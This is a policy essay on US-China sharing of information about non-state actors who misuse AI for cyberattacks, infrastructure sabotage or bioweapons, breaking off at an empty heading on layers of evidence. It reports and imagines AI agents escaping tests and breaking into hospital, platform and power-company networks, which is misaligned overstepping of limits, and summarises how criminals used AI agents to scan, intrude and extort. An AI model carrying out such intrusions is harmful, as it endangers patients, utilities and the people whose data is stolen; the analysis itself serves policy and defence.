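# How the United States and China could share information on non-state actors who use AI for cyberattacks, infrastructure sabotage or biological weapons

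## What Washington and Beijing have agreed and proposed

Under proposed information sharing, the American and Chinese governments would tell each other about non-state actors who use AI to break into computer networks, sabotage infrastructure or develop biological weapons. A non-state actor is a person or group that does not act under the authority of any state, such as a criminal gang, a terrorist group or a lone attacker. American and Chinese companies develop the great majority of the leading AI models, so anyone who misuses a leading model, anywhere in the world, is probably using an American or Chinese one.

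In September 2026 President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication line for AI incidents (the "incident channel"). Their governments afterwards published a few sentences on AI, which do not mention non-state actors or list what one side would tell the other. Officials have spoken about misuse on other occasions, and scholars from both countries have proposed in some detail what to share.

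### The official record, 2024 to 2026

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that a White House National Security Council official and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American side. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China's science ministry, its internet regulator and other agencies took part in support. It adds that Beijing treated the talks as a major part of the wider relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

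The Geneva talks achieved little, which Zheng Lefeng, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, attributes to differing perceptions of the threat, differing policies and the change of administration in Washington. Later in 2024, in Lima, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the new dialogue began, Asia Society counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva channel lapsed when Trump took office, as did the State Department post whose holder had helped to lead it. According to Zheng, Trump and Xi called for more cooperation on AI when they met in Busan, South Korea, in 2025.

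Trump then visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments on AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke in Beijing that month of a protocol to keep non-state actors from getting hold of powerful models. His remark ties the official talks directly to non-state actors, but it concerns preventing access to models rather than telling another government that somebody has already misused one.

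Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, helped prepare for the autumn by sounding out Chinese counterparts on the American proposals, Laurie Chen reported for Reuters. Bessent met Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit, and focused on setting up the channel, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. On 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", as translated in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

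The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, Washington time. The Chinese government published a list of eight outcomes the next day, which appeared as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American wording on AI, reproduced in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is almost the same as the Chinese. The texts differ on whether the two countries "established" the dialogue (American) or "agree on the establishment" of it (Chinese), and on whether the next exchange will be "by November 2026" (American) or "in November 2026" (Chinese). Both governments give the purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and each devotes one sentence to the channel.

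The visible difference between the American and Chinese texts is that the American one uses "super intelligence", or SI, where the Chinese one uses AI. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but the Trump administration uses the two-word form for AI in general, so an "SI incident" need not involve an unusually advanced model. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed on the term. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports, and its own texts still use AI.

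According to another item on the Chinese list, the two countries' drug and law enforcement agencies jointly solved several cases and arrested dozens of suspects. The item on AI includes no comparable results of cooperation against non-state actors.

Trump set limits at once, telling reporters on 26 September, "I'm not looking to open it up", because the United States was in the lead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. Both men were talking about technology and regulation, and neither statement rules out passing on a warning about a criminal group. But a detailed account of how somebody misused an American model also shows what that model can do, and Trump's objection would begin to apply there.

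On 10 November Bessent described the plans for the next round in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), he said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. They also expected to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. Four days later AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reported that the leaders would work out the details of the channel at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November.

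It is unclear whether they did so. Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Chinese account of the talks included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI and drug controls. The American government had not yet published an account when Bloomberg reported on the meeting in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, carried by The Straits Times. Bloomberg noted no major breakthrough. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Xi spoke of working together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both statements. The following week, VOA, the American government's international broadcaster,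 pointed out that no written statement after the talks included the military understanding.

Neither Bloomberg nor VOA, in their coverage of the Shenzhen meeting, reported which US and Chinese offices the channel would connect or when it would open. The leaders expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

### Whether the channel covers misuse by third parties

Neither government defined "incident" in the September texts, and the reported outcomes of Shenzhen do not settle what it means. The definition matters because the word can cover two quite different situations.

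Suppose a laboratory in California is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself, and the agent breaks into a hospital network in Shanghai. The American government can find out which company ran the agent. Its notice (a message from one government to the other about a particular case) would mainly assure Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. Now suppose an extortion gang in a third country uses an American AI model to help it break into the same network. An American company may hold records of the gang's accounts, the Chinese authorities hold the damaged machines, and neither government is responsible. A useful notice would have to include evidence about people, and perhaps a request to trace or arrest them. Police and intelligence agencies guard such evidence far more closely than an engineer's account of a failed test.

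However, the two cases might look much alike from inside the hospital for the first few hours or days, which is the best reason for letting one channel handle both. A text from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that when the two powers mistrust each other, either could easily misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as deliberate escalation.

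Much of the public discussion has been about a country's own models because of what happened over the summer. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, expects a focus on incidents that do grave damage, whether physical or economic. His example is an AI system that attacks a hospital's computers by accident and forces the hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson has a broader range of incidents in mind, including both accidents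 during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI.

Stephen Wu, an investor whom AFP quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line.

The official statements do not settle whether the two governments would share information on non-state actors. The American proposal of 20 September set the threshold at a threat to national security, which a terrorist attack using AI would meet as readily as a runaway agent. Xi's words about malicious use also cover third parties, but he was describing the dialogue and did not mention the channel. Bessent's remark in May concerned a protocol on access. None of these statements creates a duty to report. The September wording is broad enough to allow a notice about a criminal gang or a terrorist group,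 but each government can decide whether to send one.

Some proposals from outside government would explicitly cover misuse. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel, limited to technical information, for shared risks: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders. Clearly hostile incidents that one side attributes to a state would go through a different channel. Choosing between channels would therefore require deciding who was behind an attack, which often takes longer than an emergency allows. The paper also recommends routine exchanges between emergencies to keep staff on both sides in practice.

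Li Yan, who directs the institute for technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, has proposed something similar. Li's essay on the Washington summit, *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, proposes a mechanism for risk warnings and notification of security incidents, together with red lines for the most dangerous conduct. It mentions both models that escape their test environments and harm from cyberattacks, but does not sort them into separate channels. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, focuses more on how to sustain any arrangement. Drawing on the two militaries' consultations on maritime safety, it recommends a standing dialogue with regular meetings and a narrow scope.

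Whatever the scope, Triolo thinks each government would first need a system that requires its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua essays

The fullest public proposal on non-state actors came out in January 2026, eight months before the summit, in a set of essays from a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. Brookings and CISS have run this dialogue, a series of regular unofficial talks between experts from the two countries, since October 2019. Mundie, who acted as go-between in the autumn, co-chairs it. Four members of the delegations wrote about whether the two countries could coordinate against the misuse of AI by non-state actors. Chan wrote the lead essay, and Michael O'Hanlon, Qi Haotian and Zheng replied.

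Chan starts with uplift, which is how much AI increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what other tools already allow. He says hundreds or thousands of AI agents could search a utility or a bank for weaknesses at the same time, and write new code as they met each defence. Biological weapons worry him most. A model without adequate safeguards could guide a non-expert through acquiring materials and making a biological agent, and AI tools might help with dispersal, an obstacle that would otherwise hold many attackers back.

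He makes three recommendations. The two countries could agree on common safety guidelines for models, so that a malicious user whom one country's systems refuse cannot simply turn to the other's. They could set up emergency lines, formal and informal, for a crisis such as a false flag, an attack made to look as if someone else had carried it out. And they could share information about those who have tried to misuse AI models. Chan lists what this might include:

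- the types of activity that the person or group attempted;
- examples of prompts and outputs, meaning what the user typed and what the model answered;
- patterns of behaviour;
- the likely intended outcome;
- the individuals or groups who may have been involved.

Some of these items would be much riskier for the sender to share than others. A government can describe a type of activity without naming anyone. Prompts and outputs reveal how a model responds to dangerous requests, and could contain dangerous instructions. A named person may be a citizen of the receiving country, or someone the sender's intelligence agencies are still watching. Chan seems aware of this, since he argues that "even limited information" would let agencies and industry groups learn from real cases and prepare for similar ones. He expects a larger benefit from detecting patterns that neither country could easily see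 alone. If a group used an American model for one part of a plot and a Chinese model for another, each company might see only a part that looked harmless.

He does not specify which agency would send such material, how serious an attempt would have to be before it was reported, or what the recipient could do with a name. He cites earlier cooperation on counterterrorism, cybercrime and drugs as precedent, but concedes that it was limited.

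Qi agrees with the diagnosis but argues that the danger comes from AI combined with other conditions. In Qi's view, an AI tool for biological design is most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak, materials cross borders easily and practical know-how circulates online. Qi considers cooperation feasible on three conditions. It should address specific problems, such as intrusion into critical infrastructure or the misuse of biology, and leave political values aside. It should proceed in small, separate steps that build trust through practice. And it must be compatible with development, so that measures against misuse do not hold back lawful uses or shut poorer countries out of the technology.

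The second condition is directly relevant to Chan's list. Qi suggests that the two sides first adopt safety practices in parallel (such as safeguards on chemical and biological outputs), hold limited technical exchanges among regulators and research institutions, and discuss scenarios together in Track II meetings. None of these steps requires either government to share case files. Qi includes information sharing among the areas that Chan "rightly" identifies, but apparently as a later step, after the two sides have practised on something less sensitive. In a March 2026 essay, Sun Chenghao, a scholar at CISS, called more directly for sharing counterterrorism data.

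O'Hanlon supports sharing information on known dangerous actors but doubts that it will be enough. Verification, which means checking that the other side's reports and claims about its actions are true, is harder than in nuclear arms control because laboratories and computers lack large, distinctive sites. He notes that states have never managed to create a system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. More fundamentally, he thinks such efforts will deter or detect illicit activity only if the major powers share a purpose and do not turn the same technologies on each other. He ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a formula for coexistence that both can accept.

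If he is right that so much must come first, even a modest exchange of warnings has little chance. The drug cases on China's September list are some evidence against his view, because the two countries' police made arrests together while their governments were quarrelling over chips and tariffs. But a drug seizure does not reveal the capabilities of a technology that both countries are racing to develop. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

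Zheng objects that two countries, even the United States and China, cannot contain a technology that spreads as AI does. The nuclear non-proliferation system kept weapons from non-state actors by controlling scarce materials, holding each government responsible for the companies and people on its territory, and relying on a firm consensus among the major powers that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. AI has no comparable scarce material to control, and it is cheap, easy to copy and sold everywhere. The problem is most acute with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, because their developers might not see how people use them and so might have nothing to report to any government. Malicious users would also look for the least regulated system, in whatever country it was.

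Zheng considers cooperation between China and the United States necessary but far from sufficient. Zheng proposes reviving the official dialogue with a specific focus on non-state actors, extending bilateral red lines to other countries through regional and global forums, and bringing the subject into the United Nations' work on AI and counterterrorism. Washington and Beijing have since revived the dialogue, but without that focus. The later steps conflict with American policy. Kratsios responded to the September agreement by rejecting any "globalist scheme of control", and Stan reports that the United States has also asked the Group of 20 not to govern AI.

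## Deciding which cases should be shared

An official who learns that somebody has misused an AI model must first decide whether to tell the other government. Neither Washington nor Beijing has published criteria for this decision. Bessent's November promise of warnings about "serious incidents", as paraphrased in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), does not specify whose conduct counts or how much harm it must threaten. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and have no means of enforcement. Any criteria would therefore guide officials without binding them.

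### Who counts as a non-state actor

UN Security Council *Resolution 1540 (2004)* gives a widely accepted legal definition of a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activities that the resolution covers. The United States and China both voted for the resolution, which aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and traffickers. The definition depends on what somebody is doing, regardless of who employs them, so a government virologist who secretly sold a pathogen would be a non-state actor while making the sale.

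The resolution forbids states from supporting non-state actors who try to obtain or use these weapons. States must also outlaw such activities, including attempts, complicity and financing, and control the relevant materials through secure storage, border checks and export rules. The language on cooperation is weaker, as the Council only "calls upon" states to hold dialogue and act together against trafficking. It does not require a government to tell another about a particular suspect. The resolution also does not cover cyberattacks.

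Li Qiang, who directs the military law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, uses a much broader definition in the essays on non-state actors that CISS published in March 2026. In a footnote, Li includes companies, academic institutions, NGOs and loose groups such as hacker alliances, as well as terrorists and armed groups. This breadth suits Li's purpose, which is to describe how China regulates AI at home, where companies carry many of the duties. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, writing in the same collection, would invite cooperative non-state actors to help draft safety standards, which makes sense for laboratories but not for ransomware gangs.

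Li's definition would be far too broad a basis for notices between governments. The essay lists attempts to split the state alongside terrorist attacks as threats to national security, so an official who followed it could report an NGO for using a chatbot to campaign for Tibetan independence. Borrowing the wording of Resolution 1540 would not solve the problem by itself, because an NGO is also an entity acting without state authority. The resolution is narrow only because it covers a closed list of activities, all involving weapons of mass destruction, so an agreement on AI would need a closed list too.

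### The dispute over who is a terrorist

Although both governments say they oppose terrorists, their laws define terrorism differently, so agreeing to share information about terrorists would not settle which cases to share. US federal criminal law requires a violent act, or one dangerous to human life, that appears intended to intimidate civilians or coerce a government. China's legislature adopted its Counterterrorism Law in December 2015 and amended it in 2018, according to NPC Observer's *Counterterrorism Law of the People's Republic of China*. That law counts both acts and "propositions" as terrorism if they use violence, sabotage or intimidation to create social panic, undermine public security, violate personal and property rights or coerce state agencies, for political, ideological "or other purposes".

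China's State Council, in *China's Legal Framework and Measures for Counterterrorism* (2024), calls these definitions precise and consistent with international conventions. A group of UN Special Rapporteurs (2019), independent experts on human rights, had concluded the opposite in a letter to Beijing, warning that the wording could lead the authorities to treat protest, dissent, peaceful activism or religious practice as terrorism. They also cited an official list from Xinjiang of 75 signs of religious extremism, including beards on younger men and face veils on women.

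According to a translation published by Registration China, China also claims criminal jurisdiction under Article 11 of the law over terrorist crimes committed abroad against the Chinese state, its citizens or its organisations. Article 12 lets a national counterterrorism body designate terrorist groups and individuals.

The two governments have quarrelled over one such designation. Beijing blames the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM) for terrorism in Xinjiang, and the United Nations put the group on a sanctions list in 2002. The United States also treated it as a terrorist organisation for nearly two decades. Radio Free Asia's *US Drops ETIM From Terror List, Weakening China's Pretext For Xinjiang Crackdown* reports that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo ordered ETIM's removal from the Terrorist Exclusion List on 20 October 2020, and that the State Department made the order public on 5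 November. The United States said it removed the group because there was "no credible evidence" that it still existed, according to DW's *US removes China-condemned group from terror list* (2020). A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman answered that "terrorism is terrorism" and accused Washington of whitewashing terrorist organisations, according to Mo's *China slams US taking ETIM from terror list* (2020).

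The removal was only partial. The US State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2020* says Washington kept ETIM on a separate sanctions list to meet its UN obligations. It also says Beijing wrongly applied the name to the Turkistan Islamic Party, a violent group active in Syria and Afghanistan. So the two governments disagreed about whether ETIM existed, who belonged to it and whether to call it terrorist.

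Suppose the United States and China had promised to tell each other about every terrorist's use of AI, and a Uyghur association in Munich used an American chatbot to translate testimony about detention camps. If Beijing had designated the association as a terrorist group, it could ask Washington for the members' prompts, account names and contacts, and treat a refusal as a breach of the agreement. It could also send notices about exiles in the hope that American police would arrest them. This worry is realistic because the State Department reported that Beijing was lobbying other governments to return Uyghur asylum seekers by force, often calling them terrorists or violent extremists.

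### Defining cases by act and harm

One remedy is to define a case by what someone did and the harm it caused or threatened, rather than by whether that person is a terrorist. Security Council Resolution 1540 is a precedent. Although its purpose was to stop terrorists from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, it does not rely on any definition of "terrorist" (Datan, *Security Council Resolution 1540*, 2005).

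Chinese scholars have suggested acts that the list might include. Qi Haotian names several in the March collection, including AI-assisted intrusion into critical infrastructure, core financial systems, government information systems and medical networks, and help designing pathogens. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) proposes that the two governments identify protected categories of infrastructure and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI.

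The remedy works well for biology. Making a pathogen to hurt people is a crime whoever does it, so two governments that disagreed about ETIM could still warn each other if someone acting in its name tried to make one.

It is harder to decide which cyberattacks should be shared. If an exile broke into a police database in Xinjiang and published the files, that would be an intrusion into a government information system, which is on Qi's list, and it might well be a crime in the country where the exile lives. If the act alone were enough to qualify a case for sharing, Washington would be expected to help find the exile. The requirement of harm excludes this case, provided that the governments define harm as only death, serious injury or the loss of a service on which people's health and safety depend. If they added "social panic" or damage to public order, political cases like this one would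 qualify again.

They could take the wording about death and serious injury from Security Council Resolution 1566, also adopted in 2004. The UN Special Rapporteurs recommend the resolution's three-part test, under which an act is terrorism only if it is intended to kill, seriously injure or take hostages, aims to spread terror or coerce a government or population, and is an offence under an existing counterterrorism treaty. The whole test would be too narrow for a sharing arrangement, because a ransomware gang usually wants money and has no wish to coerce a government.

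Officials would still have to judge intent, because when police stop a plot before anyone is harmed, the case for sharing it depends on what the plotters meant to do. Xiao, in the March collection, notes continuing international disagreement over whether to assess risk by the actor's intention or by the effect on the wider system. The definition also would not protect anyone against a false accusation, since a government could describe a dissident as a hacker who had attacked a water plant. Describing the act first, and withholding names until the other side has supplied evidence, would reduce that danger but not remove it.

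### Four questions for a threshold

Even a well-drawn list of acts would let in thousands of minor cases, so the governments would also need a threshold. Sun Chenghao of CISS told The Straits Times for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that agreed protocols for classifying incidents would help the two sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Neither side has published one. As an illustration, an official could ask four questions:

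1. How severe is the harm, or the harm that somebody attempted?
2. What did AI add?
3. Does the case touch the other country?
4. Can the recipient do anything about it?

Both countries already grade domestic cyber incidents by severity. The American scale, which the White House published in 2016, runs from 0 to 5. An incident counts as significant from level 3, where it is likely to have a demonstrable effect on public health or safety, national security, the economy or certain other interests. China uses four grades, from ordinary to especially major. In 2025 its internet regulator issued new reporting rules with a guide to grading, which Li Qiang cites among China's early-warning measures. The guide relies heavily on quantities such as hours of outage, people affected, personal records leaked and money lost.

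These scales would help an official make a first selection, but their levels do not match, and neither was designed for deciding what to tell a foreign government. A scale that counts damage also gives a low score to a dangerous attempt that failed. The American scale handles attempts better because it accounts for the attacker's intent. Neither scale covers biological plots. Xiao describes a broad international view that chemical, biological and nuclear misuse is less likely than cyberattacks but would have extremely grave consequences. Severity therefore has to include the harm that could have happened.

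The question about AI keeps the channel from being used for general police matters. Attackers now use AI for so many tasks that its use alone means little. In the March collection, Sun cites teenagers who used generative AI to write manifestos or organise their ideas before violent attacks in Europe and the United States. After the attack on the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow in March 2024, supporters of Islamic State's Khorasan branch circulated a video in which an AI-generated newsreader presented the claim of responsibility. A manifesto or a propaganda video does not give anyone the means to kill. AI's contribution should count when it lets people do something they could not have done otherwise, or do it much faster or against many more targets. Officials will rarely be certain of this in the first hours, so reasonable evidence that AI did a substantial part of the work should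 be enough.

A case can involve the other country because victims or suspects are there, or because the attackers rented servers or bought materials there. The use of an AI model developed in the other country is a weaker connection. Most leading models are American or Chinese, so almost every serious case would qualify if that were enough. If a case involves a contagious pathogen, the connection hardly needs proving, because an outbreak could reach either country.

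A notice may also reveal how the sender got the information. That risk is easier to justify if the recipient can seize a server, stop a shipment, warn the operators of similar equipment or arrest somebody. But a message assuring the other government that an incident was not a deliberate attack may be worth sending even if the recipient can do nothing except refrain from retaliating.

A case should be shared only if it involves severe harm, actual or attempted, and the recipient can do something useful in response. The questions about AI and about the link to the other country can be more flexible, and a weak answer to either should not hold up a warning when mass deaths are possible.

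### Why ordinary fraud would flood the channel

AI-assisted fraud easily passes three of the four questions. AI lets a small group write convincing messages in any language, imitate voices and approach thousands of people at once. The victims, callers and bank accounts are often in different countries, and police where the callers or accounts are can freeze money or make arrests. But a single fraud rarely threatens life or an essential service.

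Without a strict test of severity, such cases would soon outnumber all others. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 860,000 reports in 2024, or more than 2,300 a day. If one in a hundred had involved both AI and a link to China (an invented proportion), American officials would have had to send more than twenty notices a day. Notices about investment fraud could then delay a warning about a pathogen.

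The two countries already have another route for handling fraud cases. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he listed cooperation against telecom and online fraud among the areas that had produced results, and spoke separately about the safety risks of AI, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xiao also favours cooperation against AI-enabled fraud, but reserves the proposed emergency communication for major incidents. Police could regularly exchange summaries of new fraud methods and use the incident channel only when a fraud turns into something larger, such as an intrusion that stops a national payment system.

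### Five illustrations

The following cases are all invented.

In a hypothetical case, a ransomware gang in a third country locks the computers of a hospital in Ohio, which has to turn ambulances away. The gang used an AI agent to find a weakness and spread through the network in a few hours, and it controlled the attack from rented servers in Guangdong. This case qualifies for sharing because patients are in danger, AI carried out much of the attack, and the Chinese police can secure servers that may hold the keys for unlocking the files. It would not qualify if the gang had used a chatbot only to polish its ransom note, or if the attack had disrupted only billing.

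Suppose an intruder enters the control system of a water plant near Chengdu, uses an AI model to help read the equipment manuals, and prepares commands that would change the dose of a treatment chemical. An operator notices before the water is affected. A scale based on damage would rank the incident low, but the attempt could have poisoned a city. If American plants use the same controllers, their operators can check for the same weakness, so the case qualifies for sharing even though no suspect or victim is in the United States. Beijing does not need to identify the intruder before sending a warning, but the warning would reveal to a rival a weakness that Chinese plants may not yet have fixed.

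Suppose an American AI company closes an account after its user repeatedly asks how to obtain a dangerous virus. A few days later, somebody using the same email address orders related DNA from a supplier in Shanghai. This case should be shared, even though nobody has been hurt and it may be unclear how much the chatbot helped, because the possible harm is enormous and the Chinese authorities can hold the shipment while they check the customer. A vaccine researcher might behave the same way, so the notice should ask for a check without calling the customer a terrorist. The chatbot questions alone would not be enough to justify sharing, because without an order, a supplier or some other connection to China, Beijing would have nothing to act on.

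A state contractor may pose as a criminal group. For example, a company working for a Chinese intelligence agency might use AI to shut down the cargo system of a Californian port and leave a ransom note to make the attack look like extortion. An American contractor could do the same to a Chinese port. The Californian case meets the criteria for severity, use of AI and a link to China, but the company is acting under a state's authority, so the case does not belong among those of misuse by non-state actors. Washington should raise it through diplomatic or crisis channels. At first, however, American officials may see only the ransom note. They could send China a short request for help with the servers involved, limited to facts the attacker must already know, because a fuller notice might show the intelligence agency how the investigation was going. If the contractor's staff had attacked the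 port for their own profit, without the agency's authority, they would be non-state actors under the wording of Resolution 1540.

**An AI agent acting without human instruction.** An agent escapes from a test in California, as in the earlier Shanghai hospital example, but breaks into a Chinese power company's network instead. The agent is neither a person nor a group, and the company running the test did not intend an attack. The case therefore belongs with malfunctions of advanced systems, which Xiao separates from misuse by non-state actors. Washington should still quickly send a notice through the incident channel. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, pointed out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. If a criminal had stolen the agent and directed it at the power company, the case would be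 misuse and would qualify on the four questions.

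## What evidence to share about cyberattacks and infrastructure sabotage

An official who decides to report a cyberattack must then choose how much evidence to send. The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* reported that, before the September summit, American officials wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had raised the idea of AI laboratories in both countries sharing information to prevent them. The article relies on one anonymous source and does not specify what information they would share. The AI companies' own reports on misuse give a better idea of what there is to share.

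### What criminals have done with AI

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described one of the first large cases. A criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into networks and steal data, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations within a month. They included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords and helped to disguise malicious programs. It then sorted the stolen records, used the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and drafted ransom notes asking for $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. The criminal threatened to publish the files but did not lock any. Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a detector for similar activity and gave technical indicators to partners. It did not explain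 how it first noticed the attacker.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminals who moved very quickly. Several were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment not to leak it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to steal data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another intrusion went from a single stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Anthropic says it detected and banned the accounts and contacted authorities and victims, but it again says little about how it detected the attackers.

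Two more of Anthropic's cases involved different motives. A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously robbed hotel booking platforms attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. A lone French-speaking activist targeted European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked, then built a searchable website that exposed people linked to a political movement.

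OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) covers an earlier stage of criminal work, the writing of malware. The company says it banned accounts whose users were developing password stealers and a program for controlling other people's computers. It linked the users to Russian-speaking criminal groups because they had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups. The criminal cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) were scams.

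Google has a wider view than a company that sees only its own customers, because its Mandiant unit investigates break-ins at other organisations. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had probably used AI to develop an attack on a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to its maker. They planned to use it against many targets at once. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the attack would have bypassed the second login check in a popular administration tool, but the criminals' mistakes probably interfered with it. Google told the tool's maker and thinks its discovery may have prevented the mass attack.

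In September Google described a criminal who broke into one organisation's cloud systems and set up AI agents there to steal passwords on a large scale. The criminal planned, built and ran the campaign in under six hours, ITPro reports. On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described exploit_agent, a system that can wait for a software update to be released and then attack those who have not installed it, all without human involvement. Google's researchers found it on an exposed test server along with data stolen from victims. Its operator appeared to be aiming at French media, entertainment and education websites, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*.

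None of this shows how common AI-assisted crime is. Companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its own are the most notable and novel ones it has found, not typical misuse. A company also has a commercial interest in looking vigilant. It cannot report attackers whom it failed to notice, or those who ran an open-weight model on their own machines. The reports are more useful as a guide to the kinds of evidence that exist. (They also cover state-linked spying, such as the campaign in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which falls outside the category of non-state misuse.)

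### Sabotage of physical equipment

Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and electrical switches. Attacking it is usually harder than stealing data, because a theft is complete once the data has been copied. Someone who wants to black out a city has to get from the office network to the control network, which careful operators keep separate, and then work out what the equipment does. Controllers often use specialised protocols, and some are decades old. Two plants may use the same controller for different purposes, so a command that opens a valve in one could do nothing in the other. Independent safety devices may also stop a machine before it breaks, and staff can sometimes run it by hand.

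AI could lower some of these barriers by reading manuals and explaining unfamiliar equipment. It is less clear how a model would get the drawings of a particular plant unless the attacker had already stolen them.

Criminals can disrupt infrastructure without breaking into the network that controls its equipment. In 2021 a ransomware gang locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. Governments should therefore warn each other about an attack on a utility without waiting for proof that the intruder has reached the control network.

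The criminal cases in Anthropic's September report offer only weak evidence of AI-assisted sabotage. The closest is an intrusion at an energy company, where the attackers claimed they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reported this only as a claim, and even if true, it would not mean the attackers could control a power station. The FBI warned on 13 November about ARTEX, a freely available attack program built around a language model, and ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) lists energy firms among the targets. However, an attack on an energy firm may involve only its email and accounts. AI companies also cannot easily count cases of sabotage, because they see what their customers type but not whether any equipment stopped working.

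Researchers can test models' ability to carry out cyberattacks without waiting for a real attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must link many steps of an attack. Success on a range is evidence that a model can complete a long attack, but weaker evidence that it could do so against a working power company. A range may have no staff watching for alarms and no penalty for clumsy mistakes, and its designers have ensured that a route to the goal exists. Officials could use these results to judge whether a report of AI-assisted sabotage is plausible, but not to confirm that the sabotage happened.

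After sabotage, some of the best evidence comes from the physical equipment: the commands that reached a controller, the sensor readings and the time the equipment responded. Another utility with the same controllers can search its own records for the same commands. Utilities keep this equipment for a long time and rarely shut it down for updates, so a warning may stay useful for years, but any weakness it reveals may also remain unpatched for that long.

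### Six layers of evidence

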